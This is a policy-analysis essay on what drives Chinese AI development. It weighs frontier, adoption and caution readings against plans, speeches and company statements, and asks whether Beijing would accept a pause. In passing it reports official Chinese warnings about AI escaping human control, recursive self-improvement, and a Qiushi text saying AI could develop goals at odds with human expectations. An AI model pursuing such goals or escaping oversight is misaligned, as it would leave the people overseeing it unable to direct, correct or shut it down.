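# What Drives Chinese AI Development: the Frontier, Adoption or Caution, and Where Beijing Stands on a Pause

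## Who decides on AI in China, and what a pause would mean

China and the United States do most of the world's work on frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the world's highest capability. Either country could gain if only the other slowed down, so American debate about slowing AI keeps returning to what China wants. On 14 September 2026, Beijing appeared to give two answers. The state-owned newspaper China Daily called American proposals for a slower pace "self-serving", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The same day, a Chinese standards committee issued a risk framework with a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement.

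These texts came from different offices, none of which decides how fast Chinese laboratories train their models. Whether the answers conflict depends on who backs each one and what kind of slowdown they meant.

### The Party, the state and the laboratories

AI policy starts with the Communist Party, led by Xi Jinping, who also heads the state. The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Party members, sets priorities at its meetings, and ministries and provinces try to turn the official summaries of those meetings into programmes. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, writes the national plans. Its 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy, society and government.

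Below the cabinet, several agencies share responsibility for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, controls which chatbots the public may use. According to a staged debate from early 2025 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the search company Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for the regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and funds projects, while the Ministry of Science and Technology shares enforcement with the internet regulator. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the policy requires developers to get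 better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour.

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, but it doesn't license models and would have to rely on other agencies to carry out anything it signed, which is a real difficulty for a pause. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, draws on a 2025 report about Chinese AI safety which found that the internet regulator and the science ministry enforce their rules selectively and in campaigns, as Party or state mandates require. Such regulators may lack the independence to hold Chinese companies to a treaty. The essay does not treat this as fatal, and it probably isn't, because compliance would depend on whether the Party leadership wanted the agreement kept.

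The local governments of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have each announced their own programmes to pool computing power and data for research on large models. Private companies build most of the leading models, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Their founders and chief executives talk openly about reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. State-backed institutes also work on AI, and some senior scientists have influence with the government. Gao Wen, the head of Pengcheng Laboratory, once briefed Xi on AI.

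### How much a statement weighs

No official rule ranks these sources, so any ranking is an inference from who answers for a text and who has to act on it. A speech by Xi or a Politburo summary comes first, partly because its wording reappears in lower-level documents. In June 2026 Qiushi, a flagship magazine of the Party's Central Committee, published an article in which Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in future industries (summarised in HK01's *習近平《求是》刊文：以超常規措施解決未來產業發展卡脖子問題*). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (14 September 2026) lists the same three measures in the same order under its principle of preventing loss of control, which means people no longer being able to direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

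Questions are passed down the same way. Speakers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 put forward "four questions" about AI. Within days, an interview in People's Daily (2026) explained the first, how people should live with machines that begin to think. By September, TC260 was presenting its framework as part of the effort to answer them.

High-ranking statements on AI are not necessarily detailed. At that conference, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, but this does not require companies to do anything specific. The joint policy on agents ranks far below a speech by Xi, yet it specifies what developers should build. The September framework carries less force than the agent policy. It is a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures,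 which TC260, a standards committee, drafted with research institutes and companies under the internet regulator's guidance. Its warning about self-improvement shows what officials and experts were willing to publish, but it does not require anyone to slow down.

On 13 September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published an essay on AI in the magazine China Cyberspace. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it Beijing's highest-level statement so far on AI's security risks, although Xi had spoken about AI risks two months earlier. Chen listed six dangers, starting with political security, followed closely by cyberattack and espionage, and he named American models as threats. Because Chen heads a security service, his essay shows what such a service fears from AI in foreign hands, but it is weak evidence about whether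 China would accept a limit on its own AI training.

The Foreign Ministry's tone on AI depends largely on the question. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was responding to a question about whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, so his reply was not strictly a verdict on slowing down. On 15 September, when asked about experts' warnings about AI, he wanted governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Quoting only one of the two replies can make the ministry sound either hostile or worried.

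Texts in the Party press also differ in authority. An article in Qiushi under Xi's name carries a leader's authority, while a commentary under a pen name, such as Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"), carries only the magazine's. This difference affects how to read a Qiushi text of 16 November 2026, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The text did not call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, and adds that some may read it as the magazine's own view rather than a change of policy. Xi also had an article in Qiushi that day, but its subject was the Asia-Pacific, according to Global Times' *Xi's article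 on jointly building Asia-Pacific community with shared future* (2026).

Editorials in China Daily or the Party-run Global Times carry even less authority. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the Global Times called the American proposals a "Cold War playbook". Such language shows what Beijing is happy to see in print, but Chinese negotiators might take a different position in a meeting.

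Statements by scientists and company staff do not commit the government or their employers. In April 2026 the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Zeng Yi joined a panel on existential risk hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. Their participation showed that leading Chinese academics can discuss the subject in public with an American politician, but it was not a statement of policy. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, was likewise speaking for himself when he wrote on his personal blog in September that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". His employer neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. A company's spending plans are better evidence of its intentions. On 13 September Z.ai said that about 60 per cent of the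 net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising round would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

### A halt, a slowdown, or something narrower

People use "pause" to mean several things. Strictly, it means an agreed halt to training more capable models, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. US Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for something like this in November 2026, when she said that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds (quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). A halt can also be partial. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* reports that in 1974 a group of scientists called for a voluntary stop to some gene-splicing experiments. A conference at Asilomar the next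 year discussed precautions graded by risk, and guidelines for laboratories followed.

In a slowdown, training continues at a reduced pace. Dario Amodei, the head of the American laboratory Anthropic, proposed one in September 2026, which he called pacing. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. He also urged tighter curbs on Chinese developers, so Beijing was responding to a proposal that combined a slowdown with a containment policy.

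Limits narrower than a pause would target particular dangerous capabilities without slowing AI development overall. In April 2026 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Western scientists in London, where the participants signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that within a year groups with little technical skill could command some of the cyber weapons that only states have now. They asked governments to work together against these dangers. Governments have also touched on such limits. After Trump met Xi in November 2026, he spoke of "joint guardrails", and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the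 meeting adds little detail.

Ordinary product regulation covers what companies offer to the public and how. A laboratory can obey every rule of this kind and still train the largest model its chips allow. Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平：过不了互联网这关就无法长期执政 非危言耸听* reports that Xi asked for clear rules on labelling AI-generated content and for graded supervision of new technologies in a speech to the Politburo in November 2025, which Qiushi published a year later.

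A government can reject a halt and accept limits on dangerous capabilities without contradicting itself. A halt fixes each country's position on the day it begins, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the reporters on the self-improvement story that American companies "still appear several months ahead of China". Beijing might refuse to make that gap permanent and yet agree to keep AI away from nuclear command or pathogen design, where restraint costs it little in the wider competition. (The calculation could flip. If Chinese leaders came to expect the gap to widen, a halt would start to look attractive.)

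The distinction between limiting one dangerous capability and slowing frontier development is less clear for self-improvement. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, proposed that Xi and Trump agree on strict containment of recursively self-improving models. If laboratories come to depend on AI to build the next AI, as Z.ai evidently hopes to, this containment would slow all frontier development, and a government that had ruled out a slowdown would have reason to refuse it.

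### The Chinese term for AGI

Much of the evidence about Chinese intentions depends on the meaning of the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). It is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can equally mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many tasks instead of one. Translating it as "AGI" every time will make a modest research programme look like a race to match human intelligence.

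The State Council's 2017 plan uses the phrase once, in passing, in a line about mathematical models and theories (Chan, 2026, *Does China care about AGI?*). The Politburo used it in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and People's Daily then ran an article contrasting general AI with specialised AI. Both Chan and ChinaTalk conclude that the leadership meant general-purpose AI. They are probably right, but the article is ambiguous. In the passage that Chan translates, it also equates general AI with "strong AI" that can "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way", and then illustrates the idea with systems that combine text, images and speech.

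Local texts raise the same problem. The Beijing city government's 2023 measures use the phrase in their title, but they support computing power, data, foundation models and applications, much as any AI policy would. Spending is a useful check in such cases. When the industry ministry made "AGI" a funding theme after the Politburo meeting, it grouped the theme with the metaverse and humanoid robots, and it described data centres with 1,024 graphics processors while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

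Company leaders tend to be clearer about what they mean by AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used the English abbreviation when he called AGI his company's destination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined it as human-level general cognitive ability and then discussed superintelligence.

### Three readings

The frontier reading is that China mainly wants to reach or lead the frontier of AI capability. The adoption reading is that China mainly wants AI used across its economy and government, and that the frontier is a secondary goal. The caution reading is that Chinese leaders take the risks of advanced AI seriously enough to accept limits on it under some conditions.

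If China's leaders care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services than about building the most capable models, they might oppose a pause even if they aren't racing to AGI, because it would slow useful products or lock in American control of the chip supply. They might also agree to give up some frontier capability with little reluctance, since it was never what they most wanted. American debate often leaves out these possibilities by assuming that China is either racing or can be persuaded to slow down. Both views assume that its leaders think about AI chiefly in terms of the most capable models, whether they want them or fear them.

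The three readings also rely on different sources: the frontier reading takes its best quotations from company founders, the adoption reading from State Council plans, and the caution reading draws on regulators and scientists. ChinaTalk ended its debate by objecting to the question, because "China" is a patchwork of people who want different things. Those differences can exist within a single institution. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts Zhou Bowen, head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the Chinese scientists most vocal on safety. Researchers from the same laboratory helped write a September 2026 paper, "The Last AI Built by Humans", that sets out five stages towards AI that improves itself.

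## The case that China is pursuing the frontier

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the Chinese state wants AGI. ChinaTalk's debate concluded that only the founders want it, which would limit the pursuit of the frontier to a handful of companies. Johnson is a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. He wrote the paper five weeks after the State Council released AI Plus, when many commentators took that plan as proof that Beijing cared only about applications.

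Johnson's history starts in 2017, when the State Council made generalisable intelligence a research aim. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that frontier AI breakthroughs were a source of national power. Beijing began trying out AGI programmes in 2020, followed by other cities and provinces. Early in 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which Johnson calls the first Chinese model that many people saw as a credible frontier breakthrough, and in April Xi urged the Politburo to seize the lead in AI. The industry ministry met in June to discuss bringing general models into manufacturing, and in August the AI Plus policy tied AI to national goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that AGI had by then become a state goal.

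Johnson also claims that frontier work and adoption support each other. Adoption earns companies money and brings growth, which helps the Party's standing. Frontier research gives China capabilities that no foreign government can cut off. If he is right, China's many policies on AI in factories and hospitals are no evidence against an interest in AGI.

### What the cited documents contain

Johnson's early evidence is weak. He relies on the 2017 plan's one passing use of the Chinese term for AGI, but two pages later he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. He also concedes that Xi never used it in the 2018 speech. He thinks Xi's call to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI presupposed AGI, but Xi could have said the same about any ambitious research programme.

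Johnson's best evidence comes from a local programme, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). It opened in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, with backing from the city and from the science and education ministries. Its founding director, Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who came back to China from UCLA, has the job of building "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, which is AGI in the strong sense.

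Most of the other local programmes are weaker evidence that China is pursuing the frontier. The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) translated the ambiguous Chinese term as AGI in the official English version of its 2023 measures. One of the 21 measures concerns new paths to AGI through basic theory, general agents, AI with a physical body, and brain-inspired systems. Six concern applications, and one of these is the use of "AGI technologies" in finance for risk control, investment advice and customer support. The city almost certainly did not expect banks to use human-level AI for these tasks, so in that measure the term must mean something like large language models.

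Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for general AI in December 2023. Both had "innovation application" in their names, and some of Anhui's winners could get subsidies worth millions if they set up in the province. This looks like ordinary Chinese industrial policy, in which provinces compete for companies and a fashionable label helps. Shanghai's large-model measures, which five city departments issued together in October 2023, refer to creating an "innovation ecosystem" for general AI (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025 年）* (2023)), a phrase the Politburo had used six months earlier. So the wording did spread from the centre to the cities, much as Johnson describes. He leaves out the Politburo meeting it came from, which would have supported his argument better than anything he quotes from 2018. In *Beijing Policy Interest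 in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide took the meeting's official summary as a sign that senior leaders' views were changing.

Johnson writes that the ministry's meeting on 3 June 2025 put AGI into "the operating system of national industrial strategy". He relies on an instruction to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". The overseas edition of People's Daily used the same phrase in its report on the meeting but did not mention AGI. In this context, a general large model is one that serves many industries rather than a single one such as steelmaking. The ministry's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, did promise to work on supply and application together, with research on general models on the supply side. This supports Johnson's view that officials pursue both, but it doesn't show that AGI is the aim.

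Johnson's argument fails most clearly on the AI Plus plan. The Chinese text never uses the Chinese term for AGI. Johnson writes that the plan urged firms to adopt operating logics "rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase means only "based on AI". Georgetown University's English version of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) translates it correctly. Of the milestones that Johnson calls "AGI-linked", the numerical ones measure how widely people use AI devices and agents, and none of the others measures a model's capability either.

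AI Plus clearly included plans for strong models as well as adoption. The State Council called for new model architectures, more efficient training, better AI chips and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, and it wanted more long-term and "patient" capital to go into AI. It also expected research results to feed applications and demand from applications to prompt new research, the two-way relationship that Johnson describes.

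But a government that cared only about adoption would also want better models, because they make better products. Johnson's second claim is therefore a reason not to infer indifference to AGI from the many policies about factories, but it can't show that Beijing wants AGI. Showing that would require a case where AGI and adoption compete, such as a choice between using scarce chips to train one very large model and using them to run thousands of ordinary services, and Johnson cites no such case.

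### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

Better evidence that China is pursuing the frontier came five months after Johnson's paper. In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities up to 2030. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That description leaves out a passing mention in 2017, but it seems right that AGI's status has changed. It also means that Johnson was right about the direction of policy, though not about the date.

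The plan briefly mentions 通用人工智能, saying that China will explore development paths for it, after a phrase that encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, robots and swarms. Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the term as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the Stanford-based forum DigiChina, thinks "general-purpose" AI is a closer translation. Xinhua's choice slightly supports the frontier reading, because the agency was writing for foreigners, who would take AGI in the strong sense.

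However one translates the term for AGI, the planners promise only to "explore" it, a weaker verb than the "accelerate" they use in the same passage for breakthroughs in basic theory and core AI technologies. They want general and industry-specific models to develop together, a formula the ministry used in June 2025, and they expect valuable applications to drive improvements in models. They set no capability target for Chinese models and no date for catching up with American ones.

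A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, criticizes the planners for giving AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages and suggests that they don't really understand what it means. They may instead understand it but not expect it soon. Costigan points out that the government's one-year work report for 2026, released at the same session, did not mention AGI. On her reading, officials consider AGI worth researching over several years and want the economy to make full use of other AI in the meantime.

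Some reports made the Plan sound more like a race. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), China pledged "extraordinary measures" in its bid to lead the world in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In the Plan itself, the sentence that promises such measures lists integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the section after that, among the strategic frontiers, where the first tasks on its list are high-performance chips and the software to run on them. The urgency is real, but it attaches to inputs that China cannot be sure of buying abroad. (Chips are of course what a frontier laboratory needs most, so the measures would help one anyway.)

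The number of times the plan mentions AI is also weak evidence that China is pursuing the frontier. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told DigiChina that AI comes up 52 times in the new plan, compared with six in the last one. Yet Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the planners write about AI far more than they did five years ago but give much of that space to its use in other sectors.

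### What the founders want, and what Beijing wants from them

The heads of Chinese laboratories are much less guarded. ChinaTalk had collected some of their statements by early 2025. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek described AGI as a destination, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, spoke of research on superintelligence and on ways to keep it aligned with human aims, and wanted his company to lead the world. Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat in the 1930s.

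In early 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba gave an economic reason for pursuing the frontier. He said that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. By that September, Johnson reports, Wu was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying that even the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. The start-up 01.AI had moved away from building its own foundation models.

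Founders talk up their ambitions to attract staff and investors, so it is useful to check their claims against their products. By 10 March 2026, according to Caixin, Chinese developers had built seven of the top 28 large language models on the Artificial Analysis index, which puts China second to the United States. Companies that wanted only to sell applications could have bought or borrowed most of what they needed, so building this many strong models shows a serious effort to stay near the frontier.

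USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, relays accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) used distillation on a large scale. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If the accusations are true, these laboratories badly want to be close to the frontier, but their method depends on someone else being further ahead, so it is a good way to catch up but a poor way to take the lead.

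According to the same bulletin, Chinese leaders have pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but have not yet put similar pressure on their training methods. If the leaders cared above all about the next model's performance, they would probably let companies use the best chips they could find. They might, however, accept a weaker model now in return for an independent chip industry later. The pressure therefore fits a long-term pursuit of the frontier better than an urgent one.

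None of this shows that Beijing shares the founders' aims. Johnson treats the release of R1 and Wu's speech as signs that the Party-state now considers general intelligence both attainable and necessary, but Wu was describing a market. Johnson also reports that Shanda, an investment firm, hired a Tsinghua professor to build an AGI company that could compete with DeepSeek. He presents this as private capital following Party priorities, but DeepSeek's success would explain the hire just as well. The investor Allen Zhu, who in early 2024 dismissed believers in AGI as delusional, said a year later that DeepSeek was almost making him a believer, and there is no sign that officials persuaded him.

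DeepSeek got Beijing's attention, and within weeks its founder, Liang, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. But a meeting with a leader doesn't commit the state to a founder's project. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. The sceptic adds that the work report Liang and Li reportedly discussed promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones but didn't mention AGI, and that an earlier premier courted Jack Ma in 2013, before regulators went after his company, Alibaba.

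The founders do have the government's permission to pursue AGI openly, which is some evidence that it does not object to the goal. If it thought AGI was dangerous, or a waste of scarce chips, it could make its most prominent businessmen stop announcing it as their goal. Costigan thinks officials let companies talk about AGI while making clear that it should not become the country's only approach to AI. On this evidence, the state tolerates and sponsors an ambition that comes from the founders.

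### Money, laboratories and computing power

According to Johnson, China pursues this ambition through what its officials call the "new national system" (新型举国体制). The state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products at scale. The system has a precedent in the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described the current version more modestly, reporting that China would use its national system to mobilise resources for AI and listing application-oriented innovation among the priorities.

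China's state funding for AI and semiconductors is large on paper. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about US$140 billion) over five years for AI, at an event that the heads of Zhipu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped chair. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, came to $47 billion. But the bank's money also covers robotics, low-flying aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks are usually reluctant to fund speculative research. An earlier state "megaproject" for AI spread some $300 million over dozens of small projects.

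By 2026 the state was working more through prices and credit. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that major Chinese banks had begun to lend more to technology companies, with some aiming to increase loans to innovative firms by around 30 per cent. He also said Zhipu and MiniMax had just raised money on the stock market. Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and power subsidies that reportedly halve electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. In his account, the state lets companies choose their own models and chips but makes the domestic ones cheaper. This is in slight tension with the American commission's report of direct pressure over hardware, though officials may well use both methods.

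State laboratories pursue AGI more openly than ministries do, and they take different routes from private companies. Besides BIGAI, Johnson points to a centre for AGI software that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024. The Five-Year Plan lists a brain-inspired general intelligence system under brain science. Much of the research the state labels AGI is on agents, robots and brain-like systems, while private companies build the large language models that count as frontier models today. State researchers could still find a better path to AGI, but their budgets aren't evidence of a race to build the next big language model.

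Computing programmes are similarly ambiguous. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains that the national computing network exists to send work to data centres that would otherwise sit idle, and that planners want to stop local officials from building more data centres without regard to demand. Both aims are about avoiding waste, but the Plan also provides for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale" clusters, the kind a laboratory would want for training a frontier model.

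### The military motive

China could want frontier AI for its army even if its economic planners are content with good applications. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the People's Liberation Army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. Gao Wen, the scientist who once briefed Xi, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers, and that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI.

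This is good evidence that the armed forces want AI, but weaker evidence that they want AGI. A drone that picks out targets or a network that sorts sensor data needs reliable, specialised software that runs on small hardware, and the most capable general model might be of little use to it. The case for wanting AGI is stronger in cyber operations, where a general model that can write code and find flaws in other people's code is itself a weapon. The security minister's essay of September 2026, which named American models as threats, suggests that part of the Chinese state understands this. A security service that fears such American models has a reason to want its own, and would have trouble trusting a promise that the United States had stopped developing them.

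Military need might also explain spending that looks like a bid for AGI. ChinaTalk's sceptic says narrower economic or military concerns could justify the Big Fund's $47 billion for chips even if Beijing doesn't believe in AGI.

### Whether private companies are enough

ChinaTalk objected to the frontier reading mainly because nobody had shown a central effort to pool resources for AGI. Xi praises the old style of mobilisation in the abstract, but early in 2025 there was no flagship AGI project, and China's AI chips were spread over many small and often underused clusters. The newsletter said it would change its view if the government or big investors radically centralised resources and changed their public tone as they did so.

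Some of that has happened since. The Plan put AGI into national policy for the first time in a way that analysts took seriously, and planners are at least studying very large clusters. But the work report did not mention AGI, and the national network pools computing power mainly to make better use of what exists. In August, the Beijing trade paper China Electronics News (2026) still described an application-led strategy and said that some Chinese technology was still catching up with the leaders and short of computing power. A secret programme is possible, but it would need many chips in one place, which would be hard to hide.

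Defenders of the frontier reading can reply that a country can pursue the frontier without a ministry directing the effort. The United States has no such ministry either, and Stargate, ChinaTalk's own benchmark for concentrated spending, is led by private companies. Few people conclude from this that the United States isn't racing. In China, Alibaba alone committed more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had invested in the previous decade.

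Chinese planners also seem to prefer that companies lead. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes that the Plan devotes a chapter to companies' leading role in innovation. It gives leading firms more freedom to choose technical routes, partners and spending on state-funded projects. If Beijing means to reach the frontier through companies, the lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project is weak evidence that it isn't trying to get there.

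The reply is sound on capability, since companies with enough money and chips can reach the frontier whether or not the Politburo is aiming for AGI. But money is a problem. Alibaba's commitment comes to about $17.5 billion a year, whereas Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The reply also undercuts much of what Johnson set out to prove, because it explains Chinese progress without a state goal of AGI. Beijing would then be backing strong companies for the usual reasons of growth and self-reliance, with an attempt at the frontier as a by-product.

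This difference affects what a pause would require of Beijing. If the government had its own AGI programme, it would have to give up something it had chosen and paid for. If it is letting companies pursue AGI, it would have to restrain firms like Alibaba and Zhipu, which it has encouraged and which have raised money on the promise of the next model. How Beijing uses the very large clusters may show which approach it is moving towards. If it builds one and reserves it for a single laboratory's training runs, ChinaTalk's objection will be much weaker.

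## The case that China puts adoption ahead of AGI

If Beijing backs its AI companies mainly for growth and self-reliance, it may care less about who has the most capable model than about how many factories and clinics use one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made this case in 2025 in The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target. They also look at what Beijing did after Zhipu and DeepSeek caught up with Western models in 2024. A government intent on AGI could have poured money and chips into those laboratories. Beijing promoted AI Plus harder instead, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. (The Five-Year Plan has since given AGI its brief mention.)

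Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, reached a similar view from the Party's own meetings. He wrote it for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, about two weeks after the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. State television headlined the session with a call for an "application-oriented approach". Johnson cites the same session as evidence for the frontier reading, because Xi also urged the Politburo to seize the lead in AI. Xi evidently wanted both, so the session is weaker evidence than either writer suggests.

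Rinehart begins with a question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who asked a panel in Washington how Xi could tolerate an American lead if he believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy. The adoption explanation is that Xi doesn't believe the laboratories. But he could instead believe them and lack the chips to act, or expect to catch up in time.

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate joked that AI Plus means AI plus "literally anything but AGI". The newsletter noted that DeepSeek's success had mostly led companies to put its model into existing products, from WeChat to air conditioners. The sceptic also noted that Alibaba and Tencent had invested $341 million in Zhipu, while Microsoft had invested $14 billion in OpenAI. The funding argument is weaker now, since Zhipu's September 2026 funding round was worth US$5 billion.

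### The contents of AI Plus

AI Plus takes its name from Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to bring traditional industries online. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan describes such plans as "call-and-response". The central government announces ambitious goals and a long list of things to encourage, and local officials and companies respond with projects, hoping for promotion or subsidies. After the 2017 AI plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Much of this spending is wasteful, but Sheehan, who watched both earlier campaigns up close, thinks they sped up the development of their industries.

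The State Council chose six fields for AI Plus: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It lists 17 tasks in these fields, from crop breeding and virtual teachers to public-security warnings and new methods for philosophy. Another eight tasks cover support such as data, talent and computing power, and only one of the eight is mainly about making models more capable. The text doesn't mention AGI, and Sheehan finds that it pays relatively little attention to frontier development. He reads it as being about what the Party can do with roughly today's AI.

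Julian Gewirtz, another China analyst, has asked whether the public focus on applications might hide a real focus on AGI. Sheehan can't rule this out, but he expects AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort to mobilise scarce money, chips and talent for AI in the coming years. That seems a good reply, because if AI Plus were a cover story, thousands of officials would be spending those resources on something other than AGI.

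The cabinet's emphasis has shifted since then. In February 2026 Li Qiang told a State Council study session to push large-scale commercial use and improve the performance of large models, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. In June the cabinet put innovation first. HK01 reports that it called for faster construction of very large computing clusters and support for companies' "frontier exploration" before turning to AI Plus. By October it had returned to applications, which it wanted to use to drive technological innovation (Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026)). Quoting only the June meeting or only the October one can make the cabinet seem to have a single priority.

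### What the 70 and 90 per cent figures count

The State Council set AI adoption targets of more than 70 per cent for 2027 and more than 90 per cent for 2030. For 2035 it gave no number, only the aim that China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". Foreign writers interpret the percentages differently. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer 2025) treats the 2030 figure as a share of the economy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* translates the 2027 figure as a "usage rate", which sounds more like a share of people.

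In the Chinese text, both figures are an adoption rate (普及率) for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications", not the share of work done by AI. The State Council does not say whether the rate covers people, households or companies. Its examples of terminals include smart cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, so buying a new phone might count as adoption. If it does, China could come close to 90 per cent as people replace their old devices, without much change in how factories or hospitals work.

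Local governments have adopted the target without settling what it measures. Chongqing, a city-province of about 30 million people, promised in a December 2025 action plan to pass 70 per cent in 2026 and 80 per cent in 2027, ahead of the national schedule. Seven months later, its AI plan for 2026 to 2030 listed the 90 per cent target with a dash in place of a 2025 baseline, and said the city would set up monitoring of key AI indicators as the central government directed.

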